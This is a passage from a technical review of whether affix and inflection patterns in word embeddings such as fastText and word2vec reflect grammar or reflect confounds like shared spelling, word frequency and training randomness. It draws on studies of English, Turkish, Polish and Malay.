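When a word's vector is the sum of a whole-word vector and the vectors of its strings of three to six characters, with marks at both ends of the word, "kindness" has 26 strings and "kind" has 10. They share six (`<ki`, `kin`, `ind`, `<kin`, `kind` and `<kind`), which cancel when "kind" is subtracted from "kindness". The difference still contains 26 vectors, made up of 20 strings from "kindness", four subtracted strings from "kind", and the two whole-word vectors, one added and one subtracted. Six of the 20 strings (`nes`, `ess`, `ss>`, `ness`, `ess>` and `ness>`)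 also remain when "dark" is subtracted from "darkness".

Now suppose that training had never taken place and that all the pieces had random vectors of length 1, at right angles to one another. The two shift vectors would still have the six endings in common, so

$$\cos(\text{kindness}-\text{kind},\;\text{darkness}-\text{dark})=\frac{6}{26}\approx0.23 .$$

This is higher than the 0.156 that Fournier and colleagues found for real derivational shifts in word2vec. A t-SNE plot of such shifts could show neat groups by suffix even though the vectors contain no information about meaning or grammar.

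The effect depends on the length of the ending. The English plural -s and the end-of-word mark total only two characters, too short to be one of the model's strings, so "cats" minus "cat" and "dogs" minus "dog" have no string in common. "Cats" minus "cat" and "boats" minus "boat" share `ts>`, but this built-in similarity comes as much from the nouns' final t as from the plural.

The fastText vectors in the Turkish thesis use only strings of five characters. The suffix -lık has four, counting the end-of-word mark, so two words with the suffix share a string at the end only if the letter before the suffix also matches. This happens when -lik follows words in -ci, as in *girişimci* ("entrepreneur") and *girişimcilik* ("entrepreneurship"), so these longer words all share `cilik` and `ilik>`. The suffix also has four spellings (-lık, -lik, -luk and -lük), depending on the vowels before it.

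Either fact could split one suffix into several clusters. Özdemir attributes the splits to the meanings of the stems but gives all four spellings the same label, so the tables in the thesis cannot rule out spelling as the cause. Sorting the members of each -lık cluster by their last five letters would show which explanation fits better.

The cancellation is also incomplete in versions of fastText that average the string vectors instead of adding them. In the example above, each shared string would have a weight of 1/27 in "kindness" and 1/11 in "kind", if the whole word counts as one more piece. Subtracting "kind" from "kindness" would then leave a small negative multiple of the shared strings' vectors, which could make shifts cluster by stem.

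### English plurals by meaning

In *Semantic properties of English nominal pluralization*, Shafaei-Bajestan, Moradipour-Tari and colleagues (2022) studied 14,699 English nouns with plurals in -s, using word2vec vectors, which are trained without spelling information. The shift from singular to plural had a median length of 2.88, but the average of all the shift vectors had a length of 0.64. If every noun had the same shift, the average would be as long as the individual shifts.

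The common part of the shifts therefore accounts for only about $(0.64/2.88)^2\approx5\%$ of their squared length. Its length of 0.64 is still well above the roughly 0.02 expected from averaging 14,699 random directions. But 5% is far less than we would expect from the average cosine of 0.295 for inflection. One likely reason is that BATS contains only frequent pairs, whereas a list of nearly 15,000 nouns includes many rare ones with unreliable vectors.

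Shafaei-Bajestan and colleagues then looked for a pattern in the remainder. A t-SNE plot of the shifts, coloured by the broad categories of the dictionary database WordNet, showed fairly clear regions for people and animals. They ran t-SNE with many settings and kept the plot with the lowest loss. That plot used a perplexity of 35, the highest they tried, as expected, because the loss usually falls as the perplexity rises.

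Their better evidence comes from predicting plural vectors. They divided 11,749 of the nouns into 411 narrower classes, such as fruit and vehicles, and calculated the average shift from singular to plural in each class. To predict the vector for "bananas", they added the fruit class's average shift to the vector for "banana".

| Vector added to the singular | Plural among the two nearest words |
|---|---|
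| None | 61% |
| Average shift of all nouns | 70% |
| Average shift of the noun's class | 79% |

The program includes the singular among the possible neighbours here, and the singular is usually the nearest. If only the nearest word counted, the average shift of all nouns would never give the right plural, and the class averages would give it for only 42 nouns.

The nine-point gain from using classes is probably an overestimate. Shafaei-Bajestan and colleagues calculated the class averages from the same nouns they tested, so each average already includes the shift it is used to predict. In the smallest classes, which have five nouns, each noun's own shift makes up a fifth of the average. Leaving each noun out of the average used to predict it would remove this advantage.

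Their classifier's score calls for similar caution. It assigned 61% of the shifts to the right one of the 411 classes, but it was trained and tested on the same data. When they classified the singular nouns instead of the shifts, holding out a fifth of the nouns at a time, the score fell from 61% on the training nouns to 32% on the held-out nouns, which is still far better than guessing.

The average shifts of the classes have a mean length of 1.2, compared with about 0.8 expected for the average shift of 29 nouns drawn at random (29 is the average class size). This suggests that the classes are real.

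Shafaei-Bajestan and colleagues suggest that plurals differ by class because people encounter the things themselves in different arrangements: cars in car parks, bananas in bunches. There is also a duller possibility. Suppose that every plural vector is a slightly shrunken copy of the singular plus a constant, $p=0.9\,s+d$. The shift is then

$$p-s=d-0.1\,s .$$

Nouns with similar meanings have similar singular vectors, so their shifts from singular to plural would be similar too, even if being plural meant the same thing for all of them. A researcher could check this by finding the multiple of the singular vector that best predicts the plural vector, subtracting it from the plural vector, and testing whether the remainders still group by semantic class.

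They compared the class averages with a more flexible rule, FRACSS, which multiplies the singular's vector by a 300 × 300 matrix learned from examples. Under this rule, the step from singular to plural changes gradually with the noun's vector, so no classes are needed. FRACSS predicted the direction of the real plural vectors better than the class averages did, but not their length. Either way, English plurals are not formed by adding the same vector to every singular.

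### Polish plurals by case

Languages with case allow a sharper test. If a Polish noun's vector were the sum of a stem vector, a case vector and a number vector, subtracting the singular from the plural in the same case would cancel the stem and case and leave the same shift for every noun. A classifier trying to identify the case from that shift could then do no better than always guessing the most common case.

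Orzechowska and Baayen ran this test on 755 pairs of singulars and plurals from their Polish data, which include adjectives and participles as well as nouns. With fastText vectors, linear discriminant analysis recovered the case from the shift 91% of the time, against a baseline of 34%. With word2vec vectors, it did so 82% of the time, against a baseline of 37%. They cite earlier studies that found the same pattern for the six cases of Russian and the fourteen of Finnish.

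The fastText result partly reflects spelling. Polish endings combine case and number, so the instrumental plural of a passive participle ends in -nymi and the genitive plural in -nych. Subtraction leaves a different string for each. The word2vec result cannot come from spelling. Recognising the word would not help either, since the same word can appear in several cases. The word2vec result is also strong enough to rule out the simple sum.

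Orzechowska and Baayen conclude that how Polish speakers conceive of plurality varies with case. Agreement between words is a simpler explanation. A Polish adjective takes the case and number of its noun, so "good cat" and "good cats" are *dobry kot* and *dobre koty* in the nominative, but *dobrym kotem* and *dobrymi kotami* in the instrumental. Word2vec treats the four forms of "good" as unrelated words. Between singular and plural, a noun's neighbours therefore change from *dobry* to *dobre* in the nominative, but from *dobrym* to *dobrymi* in the instrumental. Prepositions mostly stay the same in the singular and plural, so their influence should largely cancel in the difference vector.

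Russian and Finnish adjectives agree with their nouns in the same way. Agreement would also explain why the Polish shifts form smaller groups by gender within each case, because adjective endings vary with gender too. To test this explanation, a researcher could replace every adjective in the training text with its dictionary form and train word2vec again. If the case could still be predicted from the shifts about 82% of the time, agreement with adjectives would not be the reason.

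## Spelling, frequency and chance as rival explanations

Words can form a group in the full embedding space for reasons that have little to do with grammar. Words ending in -ness, for example, may lie close together because the model builds their vectors from the same letters, because they are about equally common, or because of chance in one training run. A control that rules out one of these explanations usually doesn't rule out the others.

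### Shared letters before any training

Shared letter strings make fastText's shift vectors similar before any training, and they do the same to the vectors of whole words. "Kindness" and "darkness" each consist of 27 units (26 strings and the whole word) and share the six strings that lie within `ness>`. With random vectors for the units, as before,

$$\cos(\text{kindness},\text{darkness})\approx\frac{6}{\sqrt{27\cdot27}}\approx0.22 .$$

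Two words with no strings in common would have a cosine of about zero, with a typical spread of $1/\sqrt{300}\approx0.06$ in 300 dimensions. The built-in similarity is already nearly four times that spread before the program reads any text.

The effect grows quickly with the length of the shared part.

| Shared part | Characters, with boundary mark | Units in common | Expected cosine, eight-letter words |
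|---|---|---|---|
| -s | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| un- or -ly | 3 | 1 | 0.04 |
| dis- or -ing | 4 | 3 | 0.11 |
| -ness | 5 | 6 | 0.22 |
| inter- or -ation | 6 | 10 | 0.37 |

Even a cosine of 0.11 can produce a conspicuous group. Suppose a list of 1,000 eight-letter words contains 100 that begin with dis-, and the words share no other strings. With random string vectors, the cosines between two dis- words scatter around 0.11, and those between all other pairs scatter around zero. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, about nine of the ten nearest neighbours of a dis- word would be other dis- words, compared with one in ten by chance. Shared spelling may partly explain the prefix clusters in the Malay study.

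A researcher can control for spelling with little compute. They give every string a random vector, sum the vectors of the strings in each word, and repeat the whole analysis, whether that is a plot, a purity score or a classifier. Only structure beyond what this untrained baseline shows can count as learned from text.

Training also creates similarity that the overlap doesn't explain. In *Grammar or Crammer?*, Ercan and Yildiz (2025) gave a trained fastText model two nonsense strings, "lyqmsns" and "ashwnsuv", and got a similarity of 0.40. The two share no three-letter string, so the trained string vectors must tend to point in a similar direction. For a trained model, the similarity of words with nothing in common is therefore a more sensible baseline than zero.

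### Words that look alike

Turkish is a good test case because its words can carry several suffixes in a row. For *Characters or Morphemes* (2018), Üstün, Kurfalı and Can asked 15 people to rate the similarity of 138 pairs of Turkish words. In 57 pairs, the words have unrelated meanings but the same suffixes. The table gives four of the pairs, with the cosine that shared strings alone would produce, calculated as for "kindness" and "darkness".

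| Pair | Meaning | Shared strings alone | fastText | word2vec | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *kitaplardan*, *kasaplardan* | from the books, from the butchers | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| *kağıttakiler*, *bardaktakiler* | the ones on the paper, the ones in the glass | 0.40 | 0.64 | no vector | 0.22 |
| *şirketlerde*, *firmalarda* | in the companies, in the firms | 0 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
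| *kazananlardı*, *yenilenlerdi* | they were the winners, they were the defeated | 0 | 0.43 | no vector | 0.64 |

The trained model gives the words for books and butchers almost exactly the similarity that random vectors would. This may be a coincidence, but spelling is clearly enough to explain the similarity. The words for companies and firms, however, have the same suffixes in different spellings (-ler and -lar, -de and -da) and share no strings, so fastText must have learned their similarity from context.

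Over all pairs, fastText's similarities correlated with the human ratings at only 0.208, compared with 0.483 for word2vec. But the list was built to contain misleading pairs, and the two models were trained on different texts. Ercan and Yildiz later reached 0.58 with fastText on the same list and suggest their larger corpora may be the reason.

Ercan and Yildiz then isolated the problem on a larger scale. They collected nearly a million pairs of English and Turkish words that look alike but are unrelated according to WordNet, such as "grammar" and "crammer". In an extreme case, *tencerelerimizden* ("from our pots") and *pencerelerimizden* ("from our windows") share 87% of their letter strings. fastText classified fewer than 5% of the pairs as unrelated. When they replaced the letter strings with morphemes and kept the same training method and settings, the figure rose to 68% for English and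 71% for Turkish. The test uses the size of each similarity, not just the ranking, so fastText's general tendency to give high values also lowers its score, but the models differed only in how they split words.

The same thing happens in models that read letters in more elaborate ways. Vania and Lopez (2017), in *From Characters to Words to in Between*, trained language models for ten languages, varying only how the models represented the preceding words. In the model with whole-word vectors, the nearest neighbours of "man" were "person", "anyone", "children" and "men". In a model that reads words letter by letter, they were "mayr", "many", "mary" and "may". For "unconditional", a model built on frequent letter sequences returned "unintentional", "ungenerous", "unanimous" and "unpalatable". Three of these are negated adjectives, but "unanimous" only looks like one, because its "un" is not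 a negative prefix.

Whole-word models, which ignore spelling, are the natural control, so Orzechowska and Baayen reported word2vec results for Polish beside those for fastText. But whole-word models can miss a group when data is scarce. In one such model, the neighbours of the rare word "unconditional" were "nazi", "fairly", "joints" and "supreme". A group that appears in fastText but not in word2vec may be an artefact of spelling, or word2vec may have had too few examples to learn it.

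Spelling is also a fairly good guide to grammar, so a model that relies on it may still represent the language correctly. Vania and Lopez compared models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. For Czech, perplexity fell from 41.5 with whole words to 33.6 with three-letter strings and 30.1 with hand-made grammatical analyses. For Russian, the figures were 34.9, 27.7 and 26.4. Letter strings thus gave about 70% of the improvement from the full analyses in Czech and 85% in Russian. Ten times as much training text did not close the remaining gap in Czech.

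Analogy scores show a similar mixture. In the tests by Bojanowski and colleagues, letter strings raised the score on Czech grammatical analogies from 52.8% to 77.8%, but made little difference to Czech analogies of meaning and lowered the score on German analogies of meaning. Shared strings surely help with the grammatical questions, because the right answer contains both the stem and the ending that the formula combines, but they are not sufficient. With random string vectors, "kindness" minus "kind" plus "dark" has a cosine of 0.38 with "darkness" and 0.50 with "blindness", which shares the longer ending `indness>` with "kindness", so a model that answers "darkness" must have learned something in training.

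### What goes into a morpheme vector

Spelling does not directly affect the vectors in the plot by Botha and Blunsom. Each morpheme has its own vector, which starts at random and shares no parameters with any other. Before training, -ise is no more likely to be near -ize than near -ness, although -ise and -ize differ by a single letter. If the two are close together after training, their closeness comes from the training text.

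Üstün and colleagues offer some evidence that this works. Their model also stores one vector per morpheme, and it learns by imitating word2vec vectors. They took 108 Turkish suffix forms that are spelling variants of 33 suffixes and scored how many variants of the same suffix were among each form's nearest neighbours. Their model scored 0.618 out of 1, compared with 0.504 for fastText, which uses letter strings that make the vectors of variants like -ler and -lar less similar.

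The similarities can still come from other inputs, such as the segmentation. For "wants", Vania and Lopez got *want* + *s* from Morfessor and *w* + *ants* from byte-pair encoding, which merges frequent letter sequences. With the second segmentation, "wants" would contribute nothing to the vector of -s. When they combined the segments by addition, as Botha and Blunsom did, Morfessor gave better predictions in four of the ten languages and byte-pair encoding in six, so prediction scores don't establish which segments to plot.

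Some segmenters use word vectors to decide where to cut, which makes the reasoning circular. The one that Üstün and colleagues used accepts a cut only if the shorter and longer words have a cosine of at least 0.25. For *arabalarımın* ("of my cars"), the steps from *araba* to *arabalar*, *arabalarım* and the full word have cosines of 0.65, 0.41 and 0.26, so all three cuts pass, the last one barely. An affix that changes the meaning of its words a lot would fail, and a plot of the affixes that pass would make suffixes look more regular than they are. Morfessor doesn't use word vectors, so this objection doesn't apply to the English plot.

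Labels can have a much stronger influence. Avraham and Goldberg found that when they added a vector for the grammatical label to the vector for the word itself, the ten nearest neighbours of rare Hebrew words matched them on every part of the label, a score of 1 compared with 0.569 for the word vectors alone. A rare word's own vector probably changes little in training, so the label's vector dominates the sum. The resulting grouping is present in the full space, but it reproduces the labels used in training.

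Morfessor's marks are weaker than these labels because they only determine which occurrences share a vector. The word "in" and the prefix in- get separate vectors, but nothing in the model pulls all the prefixes together. The marks therefore can't explain why un- is near dis-, though they can affect what "un-" represents in the plot, since a wrongly cut "uncle" or "unanimous" would contribute to the same vector as "unkind".

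The training objective can also create structure in the embeddings. *Morpheus* (2026) describes a Turkish model trained to pull all the inflected forms of a root together, and it includes a t-SNE plot of eight such families. Tidy families in this plot confirm that the training worked as intended. The paper also reports that number and case are harder for a classifier to recover from the vectors, because the training has removed much of the difference between forms of the same root.

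Shared stems are a more likely explanation for one of the groups that Botha and Blunsom named, -ize, -izing and -ization. If all three attach to "global", "modern" and "national", each suffix vector can pick up some of the political and economic meaning that these words share. One test is to split the stems at random into two halves and retrain with a separate vector for each suffix in each half. The -ize of the first half and the -ization of the second then have no stems in common, so if they are still neighbours, the group doesn't depend on shared stems.

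Grammatical class could explain the negation group. The prefixes un- and in- mostly form adjectives, and adjectives appear in similar contexts whether or not they are negative. If class is the reason, un- should be about as close to over- and ultra- as to in-, and further from dis-, which often forms verbs. If negation matters, dis- should be closer to un- than over- is.

Grammatical form can also correlate with topic. In Avraham and Goldberg's whole-word vectors, the masculine Hebrew verb for "fell" had neighbours meaning "was killed" and "was injured", because the one who falls is often a soldier, a masculine noun. The neighbours of the feminine form meant "was annexed" and "was occupied", because "land" and "state" are feminine. When a plot separates masculine verbs from feminine ones, part of the separation can therefore come from topic, though a reader might attribute all of it to gender.

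### Common words and rare words

Word frequency affects the vectors even when the text has no meaning. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, trained skip-gram, GloVe and fastText on the English Wikipedia and compared random pairs of words. On average, pairs of very common words were the most similar. To test whether common words really are more alike, they put all the words of Wikipedia in random order, which kept each word's frequency but destroyed its contexts, and trained again. Similarity still depended on frequency, with all three methods and in all 78 combinations of settings tried. In the skip-gram vectors, words of different frequency occupied different regions, and the first two principal components closely followed frequency.

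The skip-gram formula suggests why. Let $P(w,c)$ be the share of neighbouring pairs in the text that consist of $w$ and $c$, and let $P(w)$ be the share that have $w$ at the centre. If the program draws $k$ random words per real neighbour, each with probability $P_n(c)$, the loss for this pair is

$$P(w,c)\log\left(1+e^{-s}\right)+k\,P(w)P_n(c)\log\left(1+e^{s}\right),
\qquad\text{lowest at}\qquad s(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{k\,P(w)\,P_n(c)} .$$

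In shuffled text, $P(w,c)=P(w)P(c)$, and the best score becomes $\log\bigl(P(c)/kP_n(c)\bigr)$. This score doesn't depend on the centre word $w$, so the ideal vector is the same for every word. Common words receive many updates, which bring them close to this vector and therefore to one another. Rare words stay nearer to their random starting points, which fits Valentini and colleagues' finding that rare words' vectors are more spread out.

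In ordinary text, frequency is one of several influences on word vectors, and its effect depends on the embedding method. GloVe gives the most similar vectors to words in the same frequency range. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) warned that words of similar frequency come out closer than their meanings justify. Frequency also affects newer models that give a word a different vector in each sentence. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) reports that rare words have less varied vectors in these models, which distorts their similarity to other words.

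Frequency matters for morphology because derived and inflected words tend to be rarer than their bases. *FRAGE* (2018) found rare and popular words in different regions of the embedding space, even though more than 30% of the rare words were different part-of-speech forms of popular words. "Kindness" is rarer than "kind", for example, and the shifts for -ness, -ment and -able could agree partly because of such differences in frequency. An average cosine needs a baseline to account for this. Fournier and colleagues use shuffled pairs, which help because a wrong pair such as "kind" and "darkness" also goes from a common word to a rarer one.

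The size penalty gives rare affixes short vectors, which can make them cluster even if they have nothing in common but their rarity. Suppose all the affix vectors are at right angles, with length 1 for the common affixes and 0.2 for four rare ones. The rare affixes are then 0.28 apart and the common ones 1.41 apart. In the English plot, this seems most worth checking for the loose group of supra-, super-, multi- and intra-. Scaling all vectors to the same length would help here too, but it would not remove any shared direction that frequency creates.

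A simple way to control for frequency is to shuffle the grammatical labels only among items of about the same frequency. If the negation prefixes are still much closer to one another than the items in these matched sets are, frequency isn't the reason. A more direct control is to alter the text. Valentini and colleagues deleted random sentences containing "he" until the word occurred about 10,000 times instead of almost 12 million. In the resulting GloVe vectors, "war" and "battle" appeared more strongly associated with women than "hostess" did. Randomly deleting sentences with un- words until un- is as rare as mis- would similarly show whether its neighbours change.

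### Training the model again

Skip-gram starts from random vectors and samples random words during training, so two runs on the same text give different results. Researchers compare the runs by each word's nearest neighbours rather than by individual coordinates, because rotating all the vectors together changes the coordinates but leaves every score unchanged.

Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, define a word's stability as the share of its ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. They trained word2vec three times on a small text, about 28,000 sentences from arts articles in the *New York Times*. For "international", pairs of models shared four of the ten neighbours on average, and only "metropolitan" and "national" were on all three lists.

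They then measured the stability of 2,521 words across many combinations of texts, algorithms and vector sizes. Average stability was 30% for nouns, 31% for verbs and 47% for numerals. These averages include comparisons between models trained on different texts and with different algorithms, so they understate how well a model agrees with a rerun of itself. Stability was higher when the texts came from the same field, and GloVe was more stable than word2vec. Rare words were less stable in a simple plot, but frequency added almost nothing to a regression that included the other factors. The regression explained only about 30% of the variation in stability.

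Changing the text slightly is a harder test than changing the random start. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, trained four kinds of embedding 50 times on each of six collections, including court opinions, newspaper articles and Reddit posts. In one setting, they drew the same number of documents at random with replacement for each run, which leaves out about 37% of the documents and repeats others. The similarities varied more than when the documents stayed the same, and in some cases two lists of ten neighbours had no word in common. In the opinions of one US appeals court, no word was among the ten nearest neighbours of "pregnancy" in all seven runs listed. The neighbours in one run suggested a link with abortion and viability, and those in another suggested a link with incarceration and visits.

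Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging similarities over many such samples, especially for small collections. This advice suits affixes. A vector for un- draws on hundreds of words and may be steadier than a typical word's vector, but a rare prefix's vector may depend on a few documents. Neither study measured affixes, so this is a guess.

The number of training runs needed depends on what counts as agreement. Suppose a plot has 60 affixes, and a researcher trains the model five times and notes each affix's three nearest neighbours in the full space. If the vectors were random, the probability that one affix was among another's three nearest would be 3/59, or about 5%. About four of the 3,540 ordered pairs would then be neighbours in at least three of the five runs by chance, but only about 0.1 would be expected in at least four. If un- and dis- pass the stricter test, chance in training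 is a poor explanation. Larger designs are feasible. *Word Embeddings* (2020) compared 16 independent runs, or 120 pairs of runs, for each of word2vec, GloVe and fastText on the Hindi and Polish Wikipedias.

Agreement between runs doesn't rule out spelling or frequency as the explanation. "Kindness" and "darkness" share six strings in every run, and Valentini and colleagues got the same frequency pattern from four more random shuffles of Wikipedia. Runs on new text should also repeat the segmentation, or a mistake by the segmenter will look like a stable fact about English.

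| Rival explanation | Control that excludes it | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Words share letter strings | Untrained vectors: repeat the analysis with random string vectors and count only the excess | Frequency, chance |
| Words share letter strings | Whole-word model such as word2vec | Frequency, chance, and groups missed for lack of data |
| The segmenter or its labels created the group | A second segmenter, or segments from a dictionary | Shared stems, grammatical class |
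| Affixes share stems | Split the stems in two and retrain with separate affix vectors | Grammatical class, frequency |
| Affixes attach to the same class of word | Compare with affixes of the same class but another meaning | Frequency, chance |
| Items are equally common or rare | Frequency matching: shuffle labels within frequency bands, or thin out the text | Spelling, shared stems |
| An accident of one training run | Retraining from several random starts | Spelling, frequency, peculiarities of the text |
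| Peculiarities of the text | Retraining on resampled documents or another collection | Spelling, frequency |

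## Whether the regularities predict text, human responses and model behaviour

Controls for spelling, frequency and chance can show that a group of affix vectors exists, but not that the group matters. If the group reflects something about English, the vectors should also help to predict data not used to build them, such as new text, people's responses to words or a language model's output.

### New text and ratings of rare words

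Botha and Blunsom trained their log-bilinear model with and without morpheme vectors on 19.5 million words of English and 17 to 57 million words of each of five other languages. Botha's thesis gives the full scores on two measures. One is perplexity, which reflects prediction error, on news text outside the training data. The other is the rank correlation between the cosine similarity of two words' vectors and people's ratings of how similar the words are. The most relevant set of ratings covers 2,034 pairs with rare English words, such as "crudeness" and "impoliteness".

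| Test | Without morpheme vectors | With morpheme vectors |
|---|---|---|
| English text, perplexity | 281 | 273 (2.8% lower) |
| English text, without once-seen words | 234 | 233 (0.7% lower) |
| Czech text, perplexity | 683 | 643 (5.9% lower) |
| Czech text, without once-seen words | 477 | 462 (3.1% lower) |
| Rare English words, correlation with ratings | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| The same, with no vectors built for unseen words | 0.18 | 0.20 |
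| 65 pairs of common English words, correlation | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The gains on text come mostly from rare words, as one would expect if a rare word gets much of its vector from parts it shares with more common words. The gains shrank when Botha replaced every word that occurs only once in the training text with a single placeholder. In Czech, German and Russian, perplexity fell by 8% to 21% on words with fewer than 100 occurrences, but hardly at all on the most common words. The German results suggest that grammar also contributes to the gains. Perplexity fell by 15% on adjectives followed by nouns and by 21% on two adjectives followed by a noun, where the endings must agree in gender, case and number.

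In the rating test, 10 of the 12 points of improvement depend on building vectors for unseen words from their morphemes. Otherwise the model gives every unseen word the same placeholder vector, so any two unseen words count as identical. Almost any sensible vector would improve on that. The stems may also account for most of the gain, since "polite" alone conveys much of the meaning of "impoliteness". A version that builds unseen words from their stems only would show how much the affixes add. With 2,034 word pairs, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.02, so the improvement is reliable. The drop on the common words means little, because that test has only 65 pairs and a standard error of about 0.13.

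These scores confirm that the morpheme vectors, taken together, contain useful information about words. They can't confirm that un- belongs near dis-, because text prediction doesn't depend on where un- is. Suppose someone adds an arbitrary vector $\delta$ to the vector of un- and subtracts it from the whole-word vector of every word $w$ that contains un-:

$$\tilde r_w=(r_w-\delta)+(r_{\text{un}}+\delta)+\cdots=r_w+r_{\text{un}}+\cdots$$

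If the vector for un- moves and the whole-word vectors shift to offset it, the sum for every word seen in training stays the same, and so does every prediction for those words. The prefix un- could therefore sit next to -ness in the plot while the perplexity remained exactly 273. Only the penalty on vector size, applied during training, makes one position better than another. The position of un- does matter for unseen words, which have no whole-word vector to offset the change, but its distance from dis- matters only when a rated pair contains both prefixes.

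Any one group also contributes too little to see in the overall perplexity. A fall from 281 to 273 reduces cross-entropy by $\ln(281/273)\approx0.029$ nats per word. If words with the four negation prefixes made up 1% of the text, and the morpheme vectors cut the perplexity of those words by 20%, they would contribute about $0.01\times0.22\approx0.002$ nats, less than a tenth of the total. Even this would come from un- words sharing a morpheme vector, not from the vector for un- lying near the one for dis-.

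A more direct test would be to train one version of the model with one vector shared by un-, in-, mis- and dis-, and other versions in which four unrelated prefixes of similar frequency share a vector. If the negation group helps prediction, sharing should worsen predictions less for rare words with the negation prefixes than for rare words with the unrelated ones.

### How fast people recognise Malay words

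The Malay study, *An Exploratory Analysis on the Explanatory Potential of Embedding-Based Measures*, plots 4,226 prefixed words with t-SNE and then examines data from lexical decision. In this task, people see a string of letters and decide as quickly as possible whether it is a word. The data come from earlier experiments with 280 people and 1,719 words. After removing errors and extreme response times, the study had 42,934 responses.

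A baseline model predicts response times from the word's frequency, its length, the number of words that share its root, the experiment, the person and trial order. The study then adds one measure from the vectors at a time and compares the fit using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which favors a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. The measures include a comparison with FRACSS, which multiplies a base word's vector by a matrix.

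| Measure added to the baseline | Improvement in AIC |
|---|---|
| Similarity of the word to the average of all words with its prefix | 90.7 |
| Similarity of the word to the vector that FRACSS predicts for it | 75.0 |
| Similarity of the word to its own shift vector | 34.8 |
| How accurately a classifier recognises the prefix from shift vectors | 17.1 |
| How accurately a classifier recognises the prefix from word vectors | 8.9 |

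People generally responded faster to words whose embeddings were close to the average for their prefix. The effect reversed when a word's correlation with that average was above about 0.7, and the study suggests that such words may be easy to confuse with related words. The best measure raised the share of variance in response times explained from 41.7% to 41.9%. A small rise is normal because people differ greatly in speed, but a word's distance from its prefix average is little help in predicting any single response.

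The AIC figures probably overstate the evidence. Each word has about 25 responses, but the statistical model has terms only for individual people and none for individual words, so it treats the responses to one word as independent evidence about that word's vector. If differences between words accounted for a tenth of the unexplained variation, the effective amount of evidence would shrink by a factor of $1+24\times0.1=3.4$. The gain of 90.7 would fall to roughly 20, which is still respectable, but the gains from the two classifier measures would nearly vanish. Those two measures also have only one value per prefix, so they compare only ten prefixes.

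Spelling is a more serious problem, because in fastText a word whose letters are typical of its prefix group will tend to be near the group's average. The baseline includes word length but no measure of shared letters, and the study reports no control with random string vectors.

The study does not use the plot for these predictions, because it calculates every similarity in the full 300 dimensions. The prefix se- has no visible group in the plot, yet the classifier recognised 20 of its 31 words. The response times therefore support the claim that Malay words cluster around their prefix averages in the full space, subject to the doubt about spelling, but they are not evidence about the shapes or gaps in the plot.

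### Affixes as functions

Marelli and Baroni (2015), in *Affixation in Semantic Space*, avoided the spelling problem by using vectors based purely on counts of neighbouring words in 2.8 billion words of English. They represent an affix as a function, not as a point. FRACSS is their method, and it has one matrix $M$ for each affix:

$$v_{\text{reopen}}\approx v_{\text{open}}\,M_{\text{re-}} .$$

In their toy example, the vectors record how often a verb occurs with words such as "completely", "continuously", "back" and "again". The matrix for re- turns a high value for "continuously" into a high value for "again", so "re-sing" means to sing once more. It turns a high value for "completely" into a high value for "back", so "re-open" means to return something to its open state. A constant shift vector would add the same amounts of "back" and "again" to both verbs.

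This flexibility requires many parameters. With 350 dimensions, each matrix has 122,500 weights, and some affixes had as few as 50 training pairs. A good fit to the training words would therefore be weak evidence for the model, so it matters that Marelli and Baroni tested the matrices on words that did not exist.

They attached six affixes to suitable stems at random to make 600 words that never occur in their texts. Ten people rated how easy it was to give each word a meaning, and found "acneless" easy and "windowist" hard. Two properties of the predicted vectors helped to explain the ratings. People found words less meaningful when the vectors spread their weight evenly over all the dimensions, and most meaningful when the vectors were at an intermediate distance from the stem, with a cosine of about 0.4. "Opticianist" is too close to its stem, because an opticianist would presumably do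 what an optician does, while "windowist" is too far from "window" for people to see the connection.

In a second experiment, people rated how closely invented words were related to the nearest neighbours of their predicted vectors. The average rating was 2.41 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.19 when the neighbours were paired with the bare stem and 1.87 for random words. The differences are reliable but small. For 900 existing words, the cosine between the stem and the predicted vector had a rank correlation of 0.32 with people's ratings of how related the stem and the derived word are. Using the derived word's own vector instead raised the correlation to 0.36. Much of what can be predicted about these ratings from the vectors is therefore available from the stem and the affix alone.

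Each matrix also comes with a constant vector, which is roughly the average meaning of the words with that affix. For -ness, 19 of this vector's 20 nearest neighbours contain the suffix, and for -ly all 20 do. Words are always slightly closer to an average that they helped to form, but this advantage shrinks as the number of words grows, so it should be small for -ness and -ly, which are among the most productive English suffixes. Since the vectors contain no information about letters, these neighbours are good evidence that words in -ness and -ly form groups by context alone.

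It doesn't show that different affixes form groups, as the English morpheme plot suggests. FRACSS could test that. If un- and in- have similar functions, their matrices should turn the same adjective into similar vectors, while the matrix for re- should turn it into a dissimilar one.

Korochkina, Marelli and Rastle (2026), in *Morphemes in the wild*, asked whether readers could learn affix meanings from ordinary books, which also contain misleading words such as "corner", which looks like "corn" with the suffix -er. They collected 7,642 words that seem to have a prefix and 13,472 that seem to have a suffix from 1,200 books popular with young readers in the United Kingdom. For each affix, they averaged the vectors of all its words, including the misleading ones. They trained one matrix for stems and one for affixes, separately for prefixes and suffixes, so that the stem and affix vectors combine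 to approximate the vector of the whole word.

Korochkina and colleagues used data from 120 adults who had to reject invented words such as "woodness" in a lexical decision task. People were slower and made more mistakes when the affix had a longer transformed vector or was closer to the words that contain it. They interpret a longer vector as a richer meaning. Vector length predicted mistakes better than an earlier measure that relied on linguists to sort real affixes from accidental ones (an AIC of 11,783 against 11,796, where lower is better).

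These are again fastText vectors, so spelling could contribute to the result. The test covers only 12 affixes. The statistical model allows for differences between people and between invented words but has no term for other differences between affixes, so its very small p-values overstate how certain the result is. With 12 independent points, a correlation needs to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Leaving out -ness didn't change the conclusions, but testing new affixes would be a better check.

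### Inflection and derivation inside language models

Language models such as GPT-J and Llama also start from a table of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Dozens of layers then change each vector and mix in information from the surrounding text.

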